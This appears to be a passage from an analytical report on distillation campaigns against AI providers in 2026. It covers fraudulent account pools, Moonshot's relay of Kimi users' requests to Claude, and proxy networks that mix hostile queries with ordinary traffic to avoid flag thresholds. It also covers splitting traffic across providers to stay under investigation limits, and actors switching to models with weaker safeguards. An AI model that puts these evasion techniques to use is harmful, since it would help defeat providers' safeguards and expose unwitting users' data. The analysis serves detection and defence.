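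The cost of replacing an account includes anything the attacker loses with the old one, such as unused credit. The \$200 subscription in the earlier example costs about 0.7 cents per query if it lasts a month, but 20 cents per query if the provider ends it after one day.

### The campaigns that companies have described

The February 2026 campaigns described earlier used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, 150,000 to DeepSeek and the rest to MiniMax.

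Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns. In one, Moonshot secretly passed requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

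The same report calls Alibaba's campaign the largest that Anthropic has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations to Claude. Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, sent previously captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up for training.

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, on 24 and 25 July over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed the same pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. OpenAI later found related prompts from a wider group of more than 15,000 users.

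| Campaign | Accounts | Queries | Period | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February report | 24,000 | 16 million | Not stated | 670 | – |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 2,800 | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
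| OpenAI's July case | 4,000 users | 16,000 | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

Most of the counts are approximate, and Zhipu's average assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts.

### Why limits on single accounts miss this traffic

The earlier examples used a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day, which is higher than any daily average in the table. A limit of 100 would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500, but it would not have slowed the average account in Moonshot's relay. That would require a limit of five or fewer, which is too low for customers who use a programming assistant, since one session can take hundreds of queries.

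Detectors that examine one account at a time have the same problem. The picture detectors described earlier need 50 to 100 queries from an account before they can evaluate its next query. A text detector with the same requirement would not have evaluated the average user in OpenAI's case, who sent four queries. Liu and colleagues' detector can combine accounts, but it would have needed traffic from about 375 such users to fill one window of 1,500 queries.

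Usage per account can differ widely from the average, though. Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges in the February campaigns through what Anthropic calls "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged over 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average.

The same could be true of OpenAI's case. Perhaps 3,900 users sent one request each and the other 100 sent 121 each. A limit of 20 requests per day would then have blocked about half the traffic, but it would have blocked none if every user had sent four requests. OpenAI has not said how the requests were distributed, so the average can't show how much a limit would have helped.

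The averages also don't measure how long the accounts lasted. If the provider had stopped each account after four queries, an account that cost 11 cents would have doubled the price of a short answer. But the figure of four queries covers only two days, and the accounts may have sent other requests before or after.

### Proxy networks

Laboratories can use a proxy network instead of opening all these accounts themselves. A proxy network is a service that relays its customers' requests through accounts it controls and passes back the answers. The joint advisory from the three US security agencies calls such services "transfer stations". The provider sees the account and the proxy's network address but not the customer.

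In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. This mixing helps accounts evade rules that count suspicious queries. In the earlier example, the provider acted on accounts with at least three flags, and an account that sent 100 hostile queries collected about 90 flags. An account that sends one hostile query among 99 ordinary ones collects about one flag and almost never reaches three.

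Hiding a million hostile queries this way takes 99 million ordinary ones. Sending those would cost an attacker about \$2.7 million if the answers were short, but a proxy's ordinary customers send them anyway, and their payments help fund the operation.

Moonshot's relay was even harder to recognise from the text, because real people wrote the requests for their own purposes. Someone who asked Kimi to fix a program sent the same kind of request as an honest Claude customer. The relay also gave Moonshot varied prompts that it didn't have to write. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with selected users who reached its models through programming tools such as Claude Code.

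These users did not know where their data was going. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic while apparently using Kimi. A provider that blocks such a relay protects these users from further exposure but may interrupt a service they rely on.

A proxy's operator can also save customers' exchanges and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to collect training data. That is plausible, but a reseller might also offer only those models because its customers can't easily get them elsewhere.

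Sometimes many people share one account. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for virus research and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider that treats each account as one person may mistake one laboratory for 5,000 customers, or blame one customer for another's requests.

### Routes through other companies

An operator can also split its traffic between companies by using the provider's own API, cloud platforms that host the same models, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory says that some aggregators automatically obscure data about the user, and that distillers switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Help Net Security adds that central systems choose routes by availability and remaining quotas.

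Suppose a developer and two cloud platforms each investigate any group of related accounts that sends more than 10,000 similar queries a day. An operator could send 8,000 a day through each service, 24,000 in total, without triggering an investigation. The developer would notice only if the platforms shared their records or applied the same checks across all three services.

Even the company that carries the traffic may not be able to inspect it, because some business services promise not to keep customers' prompts and answers. According to Anthropic, the developers of a platform for life-science researchers used such a service to hide the content of requests sent from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A distiller could use the same route, though this case did not involve distillation. Ending the promise for all customers would help investigators but harm hospitals, law firms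 and others with confidential material.

OpenAI has started to address these routes. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts that used their services in the July campaign, and plans to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own services.

### How providers link accounts

To find an operator with many accounts, a provider looks for things they have in common. Besides the shared payment methods mentioned earlier, Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent requests at coordinated times and followed identical patterns. Each kind of evidence has innocent explanations too:

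| Evidence | Why it suggests one operator | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Several accounts use the same card | An employer pays for its staff |
| Network | Requests come from the same address | People share an office or a university network |
| Timing | Accounts start and stop together | Customers use the same scheduled software |
| Prompts | Accounts send variations of one template | Many people use a popular template |

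Anthropic gives an example of the last kind, a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Ordinary use could easily explain one such prompt, but it is a much less likely explanation for tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Combining several kinds of evidence can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. If the pieces of evidence are independent,

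$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3$$

where each $r$ is how many times more common that piece of evidence is among pairs of accounts with the same operator than among other pairs. Suppose the initial odds that two accounts have the same operator are 1 to 10,000. A shared network address is 100 times as common among accounts with one operator, matching times 50 times and a matching template 200 times.

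| Evidence | Odds of a common operator | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Network address and timing | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Network address, timing and template | 100 to 1 | 99% |

These figures are invented, and real evidence is rarely independent. The staff of one company may share an office, a payment card, working hours and an approved prompt, so multiplying the ratios would make their accounts look almost certain to belong to a single operator. In a sense they do, since the staff all work for the same company, but that company is honest, so the provider also has to check what the accounts are doing.

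Links can also form chains. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a provider may put all three in one group. A single false link can then connect an honest customer to thousands of fraudulent accounts. This risk grows when attackers use residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Anthropic says Alibaba's accounts used such proxies, along with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which would weaken network and payment evidence.

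Once a provider has linked accounts correctly, it can apply its limits to the whole group. The average account in Moonshot's relay sent about six requests a day, but the group sent 30,000. The provider can also ask for identification on the group's accounts, as Anthropic does when it detects signs of resale or use from unsupported countries, and ban the accounts that fail the check.

Linking accounts to a single operator matters more for text than for embeddings protected by B4B. An attacker can put text from any number of accounts straight into the same training set, but B4B transforms each account's embeddings differently, so they can't be combined as directly.

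### What companies gain by sharing information

An operator who uses several providers leaves part of the evidence with each of them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu sought to give GLM-5.3 cybersecurity skills by collecting answers to hacking challenges from another American company's best model and using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. One provider would have seen requests to solve security exercises and the other requests to grade the answers, but their combined records would suggest a training pipeline.

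Sharing information also helps when several laboratories use the same proxy network. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If one company warns the others about such a network, a single investigation can expose several campaigns.

In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also said that partners who had seen the same operators helped confirm some of its attributions. OpenAI shared its findings from July through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai notes that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a mechanism through the forum to coordinate against unauthorised distillation.

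Some kinds of shared information are more useful than others. A blocked network address may be out of date within days, while a description of a prompt template may stay useful until the attacker rewrites it. Sharing customer records would make it even easier to link accounts, but it would also do more harm to honest customers who were wrongly suspected. A customer banned by mistake at one provider might then lose access to all the others, with no obvious place to appeal. Companies' fear of competition law also limits what they share.

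Sharing warnings between companies can't remove every weak point. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to obtain cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A warning about Zhipu would have helped that other company only if it could recognise Zhipu's accounts or block the requests.

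### The September advisory and the replies

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September 2026 says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of \$5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

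The agencies also recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. This would help detect operators who divide their traffic among these services, but the advisory doesn't require anyone to take part.

Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the advisory's detail about each company unusually specific. But some of that detail is hard to reconcile with release dates. The advisory lists models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have been trained on GPT-5's outputs, so the advisory may be wrong about the dates rather than the distillation.

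Its list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed a fraudulent account to use it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that China rejected the advisory's claims. Before the advisory appeared, the centre at Fudan University had described the American campaign against distillation as a sign of unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open-source models. Such unease may explain why the US government took up the issue, but it doesn't show whether the alleged distillation campaigns took place.

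The best-documented reply from a company is Moonshot's, and it came before the advisory. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable for its Kimi K3 model. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied that distillation had produced K3. The denial doesn't settle whether people working for Moonshot extracted data from Claude or GPT, because it concerns only how the company made K3. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters when Anthropic repeated its accusations against Z.ai in October.

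Training on a competitor's output isn't limited to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The admission doesn't show that xAI used fraudulent accounts or worked on a similar scale.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

The accusations involve four separate claims: the accounts existed, one operator controlled them, the operator worked for a particular company, and that company used the answers for training. The provider's own records can support the first two. The last two usually need more evidence, and the accusing companies have published little of it.

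OpenAI attributes what it calls a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether one actor was behind all of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this attribution. OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". The total of 15,000 users therefore does not show how many accounts Moonshot had.

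Anthropic says more about its methods. Besides linking requests to Moonshot's staff, it compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. But it hasn't released the underlying records. In its September report, Anthropic gives details that other investigators can check for a group of fake dating apps, including domains and a network address, but it gives nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns.

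Publishing such evidence would show operators which mistakes to avoid and might expose other customers' data, so there are good reasons to withhold it. An independent auditor could make the claims easier to trust by examining the records in confidence.

Deciding what the queries were for also takes some judgement. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described the 16 million exchanges as what Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". Some of them may have had other uses. According to Anthropic, for example, Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its research infrastructure. That would still break Anthropic's rules, but using Claude's answers to fix a company's software is different from training a model on them.

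The accusers share information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agencies based part of their advisory on Anthropic's findings, the two accounts don't independently confirm each other. The accounts also differ in an important way on Claude Fable 5. The advisory says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from it to train K3, while Anthropic's report two days later describes campaigns against the company's Opus models and mentions only a failed attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other sources, but outsiders can't judge this unless the agencies publish more.

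### What bans achieved

Bans have not stopped distillation. Engadget reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were banning suspected distillers in early 2025, but the campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026 were much larger than any that had been disclosed by then. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours in the proxy networks Anthropic studied, although Anthropic's February announcement gives no time. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. The developers of the life-science platform regained access within days of a ban in May, and within weeks were using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

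Public accusations did not necessarily stop the querying any faster. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, wrote on 3 July that Anthropic had accused Alibaba the week before. Anthropic's count of 151 million exchanges runs into July, so some may have followed the accusation, but the report doesn't break the total down by month.

How much bans disrupt an operator depends on how long accounts last and how quickly replacements are ready. If an account works for $L$ hours and takes $R$ hours to replace, the account or its replacement is available for a share $L/(L+R)$ of the time. With a replacement time of five hours, that share is 98% for accounts that last ten days and 71% for accounts that last 12 hours. An operator with spare accounts ready loses almost no time and pays only for the replacements.

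OpenAI may have achieved more in July. It says it had fully disrupted the wider group by 28 July, three days after the last spike in requests. It banned accounts, tightened sign-up controls and fixed the flaw that had exposed its models' reasoning. The old attack would no longer have worked from new accounts, so the fix probably mattered at least as much as the bans. OpenAI hasn't said whether the same operators returned with another method.

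A provider also has to choose when to act. If it bans accounts as soon as they look suspicious, the operator can replace them gradually and learn what gave them away. Anthropic instead tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them all together. That makes it harder for the operator to move traffic to accounts the provider has missed, but the investigation takes time. At Alibaba's peak, each extra day of investigation would have let Alibaba collect almost three million more exchanges.
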